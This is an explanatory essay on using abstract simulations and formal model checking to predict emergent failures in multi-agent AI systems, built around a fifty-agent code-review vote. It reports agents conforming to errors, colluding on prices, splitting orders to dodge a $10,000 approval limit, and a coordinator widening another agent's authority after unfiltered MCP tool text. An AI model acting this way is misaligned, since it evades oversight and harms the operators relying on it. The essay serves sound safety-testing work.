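# Can abstract simulations predict emergent failures of multi-agent AI systems?

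## Multi-agent AI systems and the levels at which they can be simulated

In current usage, an AI agent is a large language model with a goal, instructions, memory and tools, which acts over many steps. The model alone only takes in and produces text, so a developer wraps it in a program called a harness, which converts the model's output into actions, such as editing a file, and feeds the results back as input. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The agent plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans again. Words like "sees" and "decides" are shorthand throughout. For example, an agent "sees" a vote when its prompt contains the vote.

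A multi-agent system consists of several agents that affect one another through messages, shared resources or a shared environment. Two coding agents that edit the same file form such a system even if they never exchange a message. Fifty copies of one agent count as fifty agents, because each copy runs with its own context. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted companies up to mid-2026 and found none that had deliberately connected different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Where agents did interact, either a coding agent handed sub-tasks to several workers, or office assistants could run into each other in shared calendars and documents. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic said that real-world interaction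 between agents would soon increase, including in shared codebases.

### Emergent failures and errors passed along a chain

An emergent failure is a harmful outcome of the whole system that arises from interactions between agents and that testing each agent alone does not reveal. It is easy to confuse with one agent's mistake that other agents pass on. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two invented cases.

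In one case, a forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand of 105,000 units where the chart shows 10,500. A purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books the trucks. The damage is large, but a tester who gave the forecasting agent enough bar charts would find the fault without running the other three agents. In the other case, a retailer's agents learn of a sudden fashion for old gaming consoles. The inventory agent orders a huge stock on the assumption that prices will hold, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250 per cent to profit from the demand. The consoles arrive and nobody buys them. Each agent followed its instructions, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

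*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the same distinction between an unchecked error that passes down a chain and an accident that happens even though every component works as designed. The distinction is not perfectly clean. The misread chart did so much harm only because three other agents accepted a figure ten times too high, so the harm also depended on how the agents interacted. A workable test is whether correcting one agent at its own task would have prevented the harm, as it would have with the chart but not with the consoles.

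Letting agents talk to each other does not reliably prevent coordination failures. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes a coding agent that warned its partner that a planned edit would create a conflict. The partner acknowledged the concern but still overwrote the first agent's code and shipped an incompatible design.

In many of the hardest cases, the agents' behaviour produces a group state that then changes how the agents behave. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes this feedback from one-way emergence, in which the whole does not affect the parts that produce it.

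### Fifty agents that vote on software changes

The calculations in later sections use one example of the feedback kind. A company has fifty agents that review proposed changes to its software. A board displays each agent's latest vote, approve or reject. When a new change arrives, the board still shows the votes on the previous change. The system picks agents at random, one at a time. Each agent reads the change and the other forty-nine votes, then replaces its own vote. When voting closes, the system accepts the change if at least twenty-six agents approve.

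Suppose that some changes are risky, for instance because they remove a security check. An agent that reviews such a change without seeing any votes approves it one time in ten. But a long run of harmless changes has left fifty approvals on the board, so the first agent to review the risky change sees forty-nine approvals from its colleagues. If those are enough to make it approve too, the board stays the same for the next agent and the one after. The company fears that the group will keep approving changes that each agent alone would usually reject.

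The example is invented, but something similar has happened in experiments. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran groups of fifty agents without memory, each of which saw all the others' opinions before stating its own. On one contested question, agents built on the model Gemma 3 27B always settled on the same side when they started from an even split. When forty-five of the fifty started on the opposite side, nearly every run stayed there. On a question about renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always returned to its usual answer, so the effect depends on what the group is asked. The effect may also be weaker in code review, because the agents in the experiment had only a list of opinions to go on, whereas a reviewer can read the code and run tests.

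### What survives at each level of detail

A tester can study the fifty agents at four levels. The fidelity of a simulation is how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the system it represents, for a stated purpose. The definition has to include the purpose because a simulation that is excellent for finding vote-counting errors may be useless for finding conformity.

**Deployment** leaves nothing out. Real developers submit real changes, and some of them notice which changes get through. Failures at this level cause real harm, and nobody can rerun the month from the same starting point. Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore advise moving to deployment in stages, from simple simulations to an isolated sandbox, then a small pilot with extra human oversight, and only then full use with monitoring. They note that even the pilot can mislead, since the extra oversight may mask coordination problems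 that appear once it is reduced.

**A detailed-agent simulation** runs the actual language models with their prompts, memory and tools in an artificial environment. For the voting example, that means fifty working review agents, a copy of the codebase, and changes that the tester wrote or took from the archive. It leaves out the developers who adapt to the reviewers, the months of operation, and any input the tester did not think to include. Such a simulation can still include a lot of detail. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town whose agents have more than 120 tools, three memory systems, live news and weather, and votes with irreversible consequences. Five such worlds ran for fifteen days of real time, with identical roles and starting conditions but different language models. The outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of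 the whole population. Because each line-up of models had only one world, it is hard to tell how much of that variation came from the models and how much from luck.

Repeating such runs is expensive and slow. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), one run of a thousand-agent society costs tens of dollars and takes tens of hours. With only fifty reviewers, ten rounds of voting on one change still require five hundred votes, and each vote is a session in which the agent may open files and run tests.

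**An interaction-level simulation** replaces each agent with a simple rule for how it reacts to the others. The rule is usually a response function, which gives the probability that an agent takes an action, given what it sees the others do. For the fifty voters, this is a list of fifty numbers, the chances that a voter approves when 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 49 of the others approve. The simulation represents the change under review only by a label, "risky" or "harmless", and has a separate list for each label. It leaves out the code and the agent's reasoning and memory.

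The tester fills in the list by showing a real agent invented boards and counting how often it gives each answer. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) queried its model 200 times for each situation. At that rate, a list of fifty numbers takes 10,000 queries. Itkin paid 67 cents for 6,000 short decisions from a DeepSeek model, so one list would cost between one and two dollars at similar prices, or more if every prompt included a long piece of code. Once the list is filled in, each simulation run requires only arithmetic that a laptop can do.

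**A protocol-level simulation** keeps only the rules (messages, queues, permissions, payments) and lets the agents act at random, by script or in any way the rules allow. In the example, it keeps only the order of voting, the board, the closing time and the threshold of twenty-six. This is enough to detect a system that accepts a change before voting has closed or counts one agent twice. No language model runs, so the simulation needs only ordinary computing time.

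This level of simulation can be badly misleading about conformity. Suppose the tester has each of fifty simulated agents vote independently on a risky change, with the same one-in-ten chance of approving it as when the agent is alone. The probability of twenty-six or more approvals is then about one in ten trillion. The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't evidence of safety, because the real votes depend on each other. If the tester instead allows any votes the rules permit, the simulation shows that all fifty agents could approve the change, but not how likely that is.

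| Fact about the voting system | Deployment | Detailed-agent | Interaction-level | Protocol-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and order of voting | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| How a vote shifts with the other votes | kept | kept | kept, as measured numbers | lost |
| Content of the change | kept | kept, for a sample of changes | reduced to a label | lost |
| An agent's memory of earlier changes | kept | kept, over a short period | lost, unless the rule includes it | lost |
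| Developers who learn what gets approved | kept | lost, or scripted | lost | lost |

Reid and colleagues (2025) use the word "simulation" more narrowly, to mean real agents in a virtual environment. Only the detailed-agent level fits this definition. The other two levels simplify the agents as well as their surroundings, and most of the dispute over their worth comes from this.

### Reasons to use abstract models, and the reason to doubt them

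The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) points out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact. Testing prompts one by one does not show how the systems will interact, because what an agent does in the tenth round depends on what happened in the previous nine. Simulating the interaction before deployment lets testers observe the whole sequence while mistakes are still harmless.

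Abstract models are useful largely because testing full agents can take so many runs. If a failure occurs in one run out of a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At ten dollars a run, that is $30,000 for a single configuration, and any change to the prompts or the voting rule requires a new set of runs. Abstract models can also simulate populations that would be too expensive to run in full. Once Baumann and Starnini had measured how their agents respond, they could calculate the outcome on a network of any shape without querying the language model again.

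Simple models can also show why failures happen. De Marzo and colleagues described each combination of language model and question by two numbers: how strongly agents were pulled towards the majority and how far they leaned towards one side. Those numbers were enough to distinguish questions on which a group could stay stuck on the wrong side from those on which it recovered. A tester would struggle to extract such a compact explanation from transcripts of full agents, even with ten thousand of them.

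One serious objection to all this is that the failure may depend on a detail the modeller removed, which can look trivial. Itkin found that GPT-4o became worse at following a slight majority as the list of opinions in its prompt grew longer, and that the decline vanished when the prompt also stated the totals. It could therefore matter whether the board shows each of the fifty reviewers forty-nine separate votes or a single tally, and a response function measured with one display may be wrong for the other.

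In a study by Baumann and Starnini, agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. On a sparsely connected network, one post spread from under 2 per cent of the agents to about 73 per cent. A model that used the fraction of an agent's contacts that had shared the post, but ignored how many contacts the agent had, did not predict that spread.

An outcome of this sort, where a failure occurs in the more detailed simulation or in deployment but not in the abstract one, is a miss. The reverse, a failure that occurs only in the abstract simulation, is a false alarm. With these two terms the question can take a precise form. Let *p* be the probability, before any simulation, that the real system has the failure. Let *M* be the probability that the simulation misses a failure that is there, and *A* the probability that it raises a false alarm when there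 is none. If the simulation then produces no failure, the probability that the real system has one anyway is

$$\frac{pM}{pM + (1-p)(1-A)}$$

Suppose the prior probability of failure is 20 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. A clean result then lowers the probability of failure to about 3 per cent if the miss rate is 10 per cent, but only to 12 per cent if the miss rate is 50 per cent. If the miss rate is 90 per cent, the probability stays at 20 per cent, so the tester learns nothing from the clean result.

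*M* depends on both the simulation and the failure. The protocol-level model of the fifty voters, in which votes are independent and random, may miss almost no vote-counting errors, but it misses practically every case of conformity, so its clean result does not change the probability of that failure.

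## Deciding which failures to look for and what counts as predicting one

To score a simulation, a tester first has to turn a worry such as "the agents might copy each other" into an event that someone can recognise in a log, with a threshold and a time limit. For the fifty voters, the event could be that the system accepts a change which the same agents, asked one at a time with no board, reject at least 80 per cent of the time. The definition has to include this comparison, because otherwise the tester would also count changes that the agents misjudge even when asked alone.

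*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fixed an indicator of this kind for every risk it tested. In one simulation, three sellers post prices for ten rounds. Their goods cost 10 to make, and the lowest price wins each sale. A run counts as collusion if the sale price stays at 15 or above, or if prices trend upwards. The price limit is easy to apply, but the trend is open to argument because the definition does not state how steep a rise has to be.

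Some failures can be detected from ordinary records. Reid and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical stock-buying agent that splits large orders into purchases of $9,999 because a finance agent requires approval for anything above $10,000. An auditor can count orders just under the limit without reading any messages. When identifying a failure depends on what messages mean, testers often use another language model as a judge. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that such judges can disagree about which failure occurred even when given the same inputs and definitions. Reid and colleagues advise checking a judge against human-labelled examples, and again whenever the system changes.

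A successful result does not rule out a failure. An agent can hand in a correct document after leaking confidential data to get it. For this reason, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) separately scored what the environment recorded, whether the result was correct, and how each agent behaved towards the others.

### Four lists of candidate failures

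Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, chose six failure modes for organisations that control all their own agents:

- an unreliable agent's errors cascade through the system
- agents misunderstand each other's messages
- agents built on the same model share a blind spot
- agents conform to each other's errors
- agents wrongly model what others know or intend
- agents with different goals work against each other

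They drew on published research and illustrated each failure mode with an invented case. They say this is not a complete list, and they mostly leave out deliberate deception.

Huang and colleagues tested fifteen risks, each in its own small simulation. Most of the risks have a counterpart in human organisations, such as collusion, deference to authority and avoidance of unpleasant tasks. The results show that agents can fail in these ways in settings designed to elicit the failures, but they are weak evidence about how often an ordinary system would.

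*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from records of real runs. Experts read 150 traces and derived a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, known as MAST. A language model then applied the labels to about 1,600 traces from seven popular frameworks. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, gives the overall failure rates as 41 to 87 per cent, depending on the framework. Those rates come from models such as GPT-4o and are no guide to current ones, though the categories may stay useful for longer.

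MAST is also less about interaction than its title suggests. In the breakdown that Meiklejohn reproduces, about a third of the recorded failures are classed as misalignment between agents. The largest item in that group is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. None of the 14 modes is conformity, collusion or overload, so MAST would not prompt a tester to look for the failure that the voting company fears. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where agents drifted towards a midpoint and reports that no single MAST entry fitted it cleanly.

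An agent can show a behaviour from a list of failure types in a run that still succeeds. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to newer models and found that, with Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71 per cent of failed runs and 59 per cent of successful ones. Incorrect verification was a much better sign of failure, occurring in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones.

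A more recent list, by Shekkizhar and colleagues, covers agents that act for different people or companies. Its 20 failure modes were derived from more than 2,500 runs with 2026 models. Some appear only as teams grow. For example, the more agents a lead agent has to wait for, the more likely it is to file its report before they have answered.

### The lowest level at which each failure can appear

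After writing down the events, the tester can ask which simulations could produce them. A simulation needs only rules and rates to produce overload. If each message triggers more than one further message on average, the queue keeps growing regardless of what the messages contain. Simulating conformity requires a response function, because agents conform by changing their answers in response to other answers.

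A simulation needs the full agents to predict failures caused by misunderstanding. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. A simulation that represents the message only as "status sent" cannot reproduce this mistake.

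| Failure | Lowest level | What the simulation must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Overload by messages or requests | Protocol-level | Rules, arrival rates, processing speeds |
| Report filed before colleagues answer | Protocol-level | Reply times and the rule for closing a task |
| Conformity | Interaction-level | Chance of each answer, given the others' answers |
| Shared blind spot | Interaction-level | How often agents err on the same input |
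| Collusion over prices | Interaction-level | How each seller reacts to earlier prices |
| Misread message or intention | Detailed-agent | The actual wording and the models that interpret it |

The table is about discovering a failure. An interaction-level simulation can show how far the damage from a known failure spreads, but someone has to find the failure first by watching full agents. If a tester sees them misread messages in, say, 3 per cent of cases, the simulation can include that rate.

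### Four strengths of prediction

"The simulation predicted the failure" can mean that the failure is possible, starts under certain conditions, happens at a certain rate, or takes a certain form. Each of these claims needs different evidence, as one of Huang and colleagues' experiments illustrates.

Three agents, A, B and C, share one processor. Each needs it for a six-hour job and later for a four-hour job. The first 20 hours are cheap. Later hours cost five times as much, more than any agent can afford without help. An agent that finishes a job goes to the back of the queue, but it may move one other agent to the front.

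**Possibility.** If A and C keep promoting each other, their jobs take 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 hours and fill the entire cheap period. B then can't afford its first job, because it has $180 and the job now costs $900. A program that lists every order the rules allow would find this outcome without a language model.

**Conditions.** When promotions were free, A and C tended to take all the cheap hours. When each promotion cost $80, C finished only its first job and these monopolies became less frequent. A simple model in which agents pay only for what benefits them would correctly predict the decrease, because A has no reason to pay for C's second job after finishing its own.

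In four of six trials, A promoted another agent after its first job. The rules don't determine how often this happens, so the frequency has to come from the language model. Six trials measure it only roughly.

**Form.** A never promoted B, who was next in line anyway. The rules therefore already suggest that B would be the one shut out.

In this case, the form of the failure was easier to predict than its frequency. A tester should score the four claims separately, and a company should decide which of them it needs. Proof that a monopoly is possible may be enough reason to change the queue, but deciding whether the risk is tolerable requires knowing how often a monopoly occurs.

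### Predictions made in advance and explanations fitted afterwards

Explaining a failure is much easier than predicting it, because a researcher who knows the result can keep looking until some explanation fits. Researchers can prevent this by writing down the event, the conditions and the expected result before the detailed runs start.

Itkin did this with five predictions about how the error of a low-compute model would change with the number of agents. He tested them on two decisions by simulated households, how much to consume and whether to work. All five held for consumption, but two failed for the decision to work. Itkin traced the failures to the way the work response levels off, and from the shape of that response he calculated an error of 0.018, which matched the measured value. The calculation had no adjustable numbers, which makes it better than most after-the-fact explanations,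 but it was still not a prediction. Itkin then registered predictions before collecting responses from more models, and the three main ones held in twelve of thirteen sets of responses.

Explanations fitted to results after the fact are especially tempting when samples are small. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, sellers colluded in one of five runs with plain instructions, in none of five when the prompt also recommended long-term thinking, and in three of five with an added persona that stressed patience and reward. Huang and colleagues suggest that persona and strategy affect how often agents collude. They may be right, but this is thin evidence, because even if the persona made no difference, the three collusive runs among the last ten would all fall under the same prompt one time in six.

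Ten runs per condition can be enough when the effect is large. In a medical pipeline from the same study, one agent always proposed the wrong treatment. The final plan was wrong in all ten runs when the prompts described that agent as highly experienced, and in none of the ten runs without that description. If the description had no effect, a split this complete would occur by chance about once in 92,000 times.

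### Scoring misses and false alarms

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios through an abstract model, records its predictions, and then runs the same scenarios through a detailed-agent simulation. Twenty scenarios fail in the detailed runs. The abstract model predicts 14 of those 20 failures, but also predicts failure in 16 of the 80 scenarios that do not fail.

| | Detailed run fails | Detailed run does not fail | Total |
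|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model flags it | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Abstract model does not flag it | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The model misses 6 of 20 failures (30 per cent) and raises false alarms in 16 of 80 harmless scenarios (20 per cent). Failures occur in 14 of the 30 scenarios it flags (47 per cent) and in 6 of the 70 it does not flag (about 9 per cent).

Overall accuracy would be a poor score here, because the model is right in 78 scenarios out of 100, while a rule that never predicts a failure would be right in 80. Unlike the rule, the model is useful because a company that can do only 30 detailed runs would find 14 failures by running the scenarios the model flags, compared with about 6 by choosing at random.

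The share of flags that are real also depends on how common failures are. If only 2 per cent of scenarios fail and the model's two error rates stay the same, 1,000 scenarios contain 20 failures. The model flags 14 of them along with 196 harmless scenarios, so only about 7 per cent of its flags are real. A test set packed with scenarios likely to fail will therefore overstate the share of flags that are real in ordinary use.

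Twenty failures are also too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. With 6 misses in 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 54 per cent. An overall miss rate can also hide a kind of failure that the model always misses. If the six misses are all of the failures caused by misread messages, the model has caught none of that kind, and running it more times will not help.

### What zero failures allow

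Suppose instead that 300 independent detailed runs produce no failure. If the true failure rate is *q*, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The highest rate that would still give such a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time solves

$$(1-q)^{300} = 0.05,$$

which gives *q* ≈ 0.01. The runs are therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure in one case out of a hundred. A company that reviews 2,000 changes a month could still see 20 failures a month. A handy approximation for the upper limit is three divided by the number of runs, as long as that number is not small. For Huang and colleagues' five runs without collusion, the exact limit is 45 per cent.

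The runs have to be independent. Fifty votes in one run don't count as fifty independent tests, because the agents react to each other. If the outcome depends mostly on the code change, a tester who runs each of ten changes thirty times may learn little more than from running each once. Even if ten independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

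The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor to allow for differences in deployment. If no failures were seen, that rate is zero, so the tester should multiply the upper limit instead. With a factor of three, 300 clean runs would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer provoking the system, for example with a faulty agent or a broken communication channel, to repeating normal runs many times.

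### Patterns that appear whatever the agents do

A simulation can also reproduce a result for a reason unrelated to its agents. Itkin screens for this by replacing the agents with a policy that ignores everything around it, such as a coin flip. If the result still appears, reproducing it cannot validate a model of the agents' behaviour.

The screen flagged a well-known result from EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language models play households that decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. EconAgent reproduced Okun's law, that output falls when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. When Itkin replaced the households' work decisions with coin flips, the correlation was −0.998. Output in this economy is almost exactly a straight-line function of the number of people at work, so the correlation follows from the simulation's accounting.

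EconAgent produced a Phillips curve, a tendency for inflation to be lower when unemployment is higher, even though the simulation has no direct link from employment to wages. The published correlation was −0.619. Itkin obtained −0.569 with simple agents fitted to households that work more when prices rise, but the relation vanished with agents fitted to households that do not. A model that reproduces the Phillips curve has therefore captured something about how the agents behave.

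The same check applies to the fifty voters. Suppose the board starts with fifty approvals and voting closes after only twenty agents have updated their votes. At least thirty old approvals remain, so the system accepts the change even if all twenty agents reject it. Predicting this acceptance is not evidence that a response function is accurate, because any response function would predict it. The failure is still real and dangerous, but the voting rule causes it, and the company can fix it by clearing the board before each vote.

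## Simulating the rules without the agents' intelligence

The voting company can use a protocol-level simulation to discover that old approvals may outvote new rejections. The company needs only a list of what the system can do at each moment and a program that tries the possibilities.

### Building the model

The modeller first defines a state, which records everything about the system at one moment that affects what can happen next. For the voting system, a state could record whether each agent still shows an old approval, has cast a new approval, or has cast a new rejection. Three possibilities for each of fifty agents give about 7 × 10²³ states, far too many to search. But the acceptance rule only counts votes, so the modeller can ignore who cast them and record just the three totals, which have only 1,326 possible combinations.

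The modeler then specifies the permitted actions, each with the conditions under which it can happen and the change it makes. While voting is open, an agent may replace its vote, or the system may close the vote and count the approvals.

To represent delays, the modeller treats sending a message and receiving it as separate actions. If a message can arrive at any point after it is sent, the model covers every possible delay without a clock. In the voting system, this could reveal that a late vote on the previous change counts towards the new one. The modeller can also add actions that lose or duplicate a message.

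Queues need a size limit because real queues have one and because the search would never end without one. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets each message channel hold three messages by default and counts any attempt to exceed the limit as a failure.

Finally, the modeller defines the bad states. For the voting company, a state is bad if the system has accepted a change even though more of the new votes reject it than approve it. Xia and colleagues searched for deadlocks, in which no agent can act because each is waiting for something, and for two agents holding a resource that only one should hold. They also searched for agents that finish without releasing a resource and for messages still unread when the work ends.

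A program called a model checker searches by trying every permitted action from the starting state, recording each new state it reaches, and doing the same from each of those until no new states appear. If it explores shorter paths first, the first path it finds to a bad state is the shortest. For the voters, if the system may close the vote at any time, that path has two steps. One agent rejects the change, then voting closes with forty-nine old approvals still on the board.

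Xia and colleagues had a language model write protocols for 48 coordination tasks, most with three to seven agents. Eighteen protocols failed the first check. In one recurring failure, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the expected number of messages, so it missed the extra message a worker sent if a tool call failed. Ordinary tests can easily miss this because the tool has to fail at the wrong moment. Every protocol passed after at most four repairs. The largest search covered 7.7 million states, and no search took more than a minute.

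### Any permitted action, random actions or a script

A model checker normally lets agents do anything the rules permit. A tester can instead have them act at random or follow a fixed script, which changes what the results mean.

| Agents' behaviour | If a failure appears | If no failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Any permitted action | The rules allow it | No sequence of modelled actions causes it |
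| Random actions | The rules allow it, and the runs estimate how often it occurs at the chosen probabilities | It is probably rare at those probabilities |
| Fixed script | It happens when agents follow the script | It does not happen when agents follow the script |

Random runs are poor at finding failures that require a long series of particular choices. If a failure occurs only when ten two-way choices in a row each go a particular way, a tester needs about 3,000 random runs to be fairly sure of seeing it. With twenty choices, the tester needs about three million. An exhaustive search finds both failures. Random runs are still useful for systems too large to search completely, and they give a baseline for what the rules produce without any strategy.

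A simulation that allows every permitted action will raise many unrealistic alarms, such as a warning that all fifty reviewers might approve every change they see. Xia and colleagues did not check that every task eventually finishes, because a reviewer is allowed to keep rejecting a draft, so the check would have failed sound protocols. A tester can remove such alarms by forbidding the behaviour that causes them, for instance by allowing at most five rejections. A result showing no failures then applies only to agents that respect the limit, unless the software enforces it.

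Scripts produce more believable failures. If reviewers scripted to reject every dangerous change still let one through, the company should fix that failure first. But a script only contains behaviour that its writer thought of, and reviewers following this script never conform to each other.

### What a clean search guarantees

If the search covers every permitted action and reaches no bad state, no agent can cause that failure through the modelled actions. This holds whether the agent is clever, confused or malicious, and even if the company switches to a new language model. It is a much stronger result than 300 runs of the full agents without a failure, which only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

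The guarantee covers only the system sizes searched. *μACP* (2026), which describes a compact messaging protocol, reports that searches with three to seven agents covered between one million and ten million states and found no violation. The number of states grew about 1.8 times with each extra agent. If that growth continued, fifty agents would give about 3 × 10¹⁷ states, and a computer checking a million per second would need nearly ten thousand years, which is why reductions like the three vote totals matter.

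A mathematical proof can cover any number of agents. The usual method is to find a property that holds at the start, that every action preserves, and that rules out the bad state. Suppose there is one token, which agents can pass on but not copy, and an agent may use a shared file only while it holds the token. There will always be exactly one token, so two agents can never use the file at once, however many agents there are. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes an environment in which coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code write such proofs. The agents use a model checker to refute wrong guesses quickly, and a separate program checks the finished proof.

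### Failures in steps the model leaves out

Neither a search nor a proof covers an action that the model omits. The best-known example is a flaw in WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks, which the security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Earlier proofs had established that an attacker could not learn the key from this exchange, and the flaw did not change that.

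The flaw was in how devices installed the key. After the third message, a device installs the key and sets a packet counter to its starting value. If an attacker blocks the device's reply, the access point sends the third message again. Vulnerable devices then installed the same key again and reset the counter. The encryption was safe only if a device never used the same counter value twice with one key, so the reset let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic. The proofs had modelled the messages but not the installation of the key. In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published a formal analysis of WPA2 that included installation and the counters.

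Xia and colleagues' experiment shows the same limit with AI agents. They put each agent's part of the checked protocol into its prompt and ran the agents on simulated tasks. A monitor blocked messages and resources that the protocol did not list, but did not enforce the order of steps. With GPT-5 mini, a small model well behind current ones, 8.8 per cent of 432 runs still ended in deadlock or livelock, where agents keep acting without making progress. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that took steps out of order. The search had not covered such actions because the model of the protocol did not include them.

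The checking still reduced deadlock and livelock. On fifteen tasks, Xia and colleagues compared protocols that had passed the check with versions that had not, under the same monitor. These failures occurred in 14.1 per cent of runs with the protocols that had passed and 31.1 per cent with the others.

One way to close the gap between the model and the real system is to force the system to behave like the model. In another version of the experiment, a mediating program handled all messages and resources for the agents. Only 4.5 per cent of runs got stuck, but agents met all their objectives in 44.7 per cent of runs, compared with 81.5 per cent under the monitor. The mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

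Modellers sometimes remove an action on purpose. Five of the 29 repairs in this study were needed because the search took too long. Some of these simplified the model of how agents retry failed steps but left the retries unchanged in the simulated tasks. The search then finished, but its result no longer covered everything the agents could do.

### Formal models of MCP, A2A and payment protocols

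Companies increasingly connect agents through published protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents hand tasks to each other. In late 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, concluded that formal verification in this area "remains largely open". Several formal models of agent protocols appeared in 2026.

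Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, modelled MCP, A2A and three other protocols, first separately and then in pairs. They made 55 comparisons between a protocol and a security requirement. Ten turned out not to apply, and the protocol fell short in 35 of the other 45. Some of these gaps can arise without an attacker. In one MCP trace, the credential that the agent used remains valid after the session closes. *AgentRFC* (2026) also lists this missing revocation among MCP's weaknesses.

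The results for pairs of protocols are more relevant to emergent failures. Of 43 security checks across eight pairings, 30 failed. In one trace, unfiltered text from an MCP tool reaches an agent that coordinates others through A2A. The coordinator then gives another agent more authority than that agent was granted, and neither protocol keeps a complete record of how it happened. Testing each protocol alone would reveal the unfiltered text in MCP and the loose limits on delegation in A2A, but not the growth in authority, which appears only when the two are used together.

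These figures are not failure rates for deployed systems. Zheng and colleagues chose the requirements, including many that the protocols did not guarantee. The searches included only a few agents and stopped after twelve operations. Above all, the model leaves out how a language model reacts to what it reads. It allows an agent to obey a malicious instruction on a web page but has no data on how often a current language model would.

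Zheng and colleagues also replayed their traces on real software, a rare direct check for false alarms. Nine of ten behavioural findings on MCP and A2A reproduced. The tenth did not, because the web connection underneath MCP compensated for the gap. Leaving a detail out of a simulation can therefore also make a system look more dangerous than it is.

Payment protocols suit this method well because the harm is usually easy to define. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied four of them in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*. In their model, an agent may take any action the protocol accepts, whether the cause is a reasoning error or a manipulated prompt. They used a tool that can handle an unlimited number of simultaneous sessions, so their proofs are not limited to a few sessions. Across 86 checks, they reproduced 46 cases that were already known or included for calibration, and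 found 40 undocumented problems.

In one of their cases, an agent buys access to a web resource and pays through the Cardano blockchain. The specification lets the server hand over the resource after the network receives the payment but before the network confirms it. If the network later reverses the payment, the buyer has the resource for free. The specification warns about reversals and recommends waiting for confirmation, but does not require it.

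Jiang and colleagues repaired the model by forbidding delivery before confirmation, then checked that an ordinary purchase could still succeed. This check is essential because a shop that never delivers anything would also satisfy the new rule. Similarly, a voting system that rejects every change would pass any search for wrongly accepted changes. Jiang and colleagues left out the quality of the language model and the security of the blockchain itself. They backed ten of their findings with code or executable traces, but the other proofs concern the written protocols, not the software that companies run.

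### Markets with random traders

All these searches are about what could happen. The strongest case that rules can also determine what usually happens comes from economics. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. The market still achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade, a share economists call allocative efficiency.

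In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls a classroom double auction with six buyers and six sellers. In a double auction, buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the class, mostly business students, quickly settled close to it. Sunder and Gode then wrote a one-line trading program in which each seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random amount between zero and what the good was worth to it. Prices varied more but still converged close to the prediction, and efficiency was about 99 per cent, practically the same as with the students. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

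A market with one buyer and one seller shows why random offers can work. Suppose that the good is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing, and that both name random prices between $0 and $100. The bid is at least as high as the asking price half the time. If they keep trying, the probability that they have traded after *k* rounds is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k,$$

which passes 99 per cent at the seventh round. Any trade captures the full $100 of gain, whatever the price.

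In a larger market, some gains are lost when a buyer who values the good less gets it ahead of one who values it more. The auction limits this loss because a buyer with a low value cannot bid high and so rarely wins. A buyer with only a slightly lower value than the others may win often, but little is lost when that happens. In a simplified version of the auction, Sunder puts the lowest possible expected efficiency at about 81 per cent.

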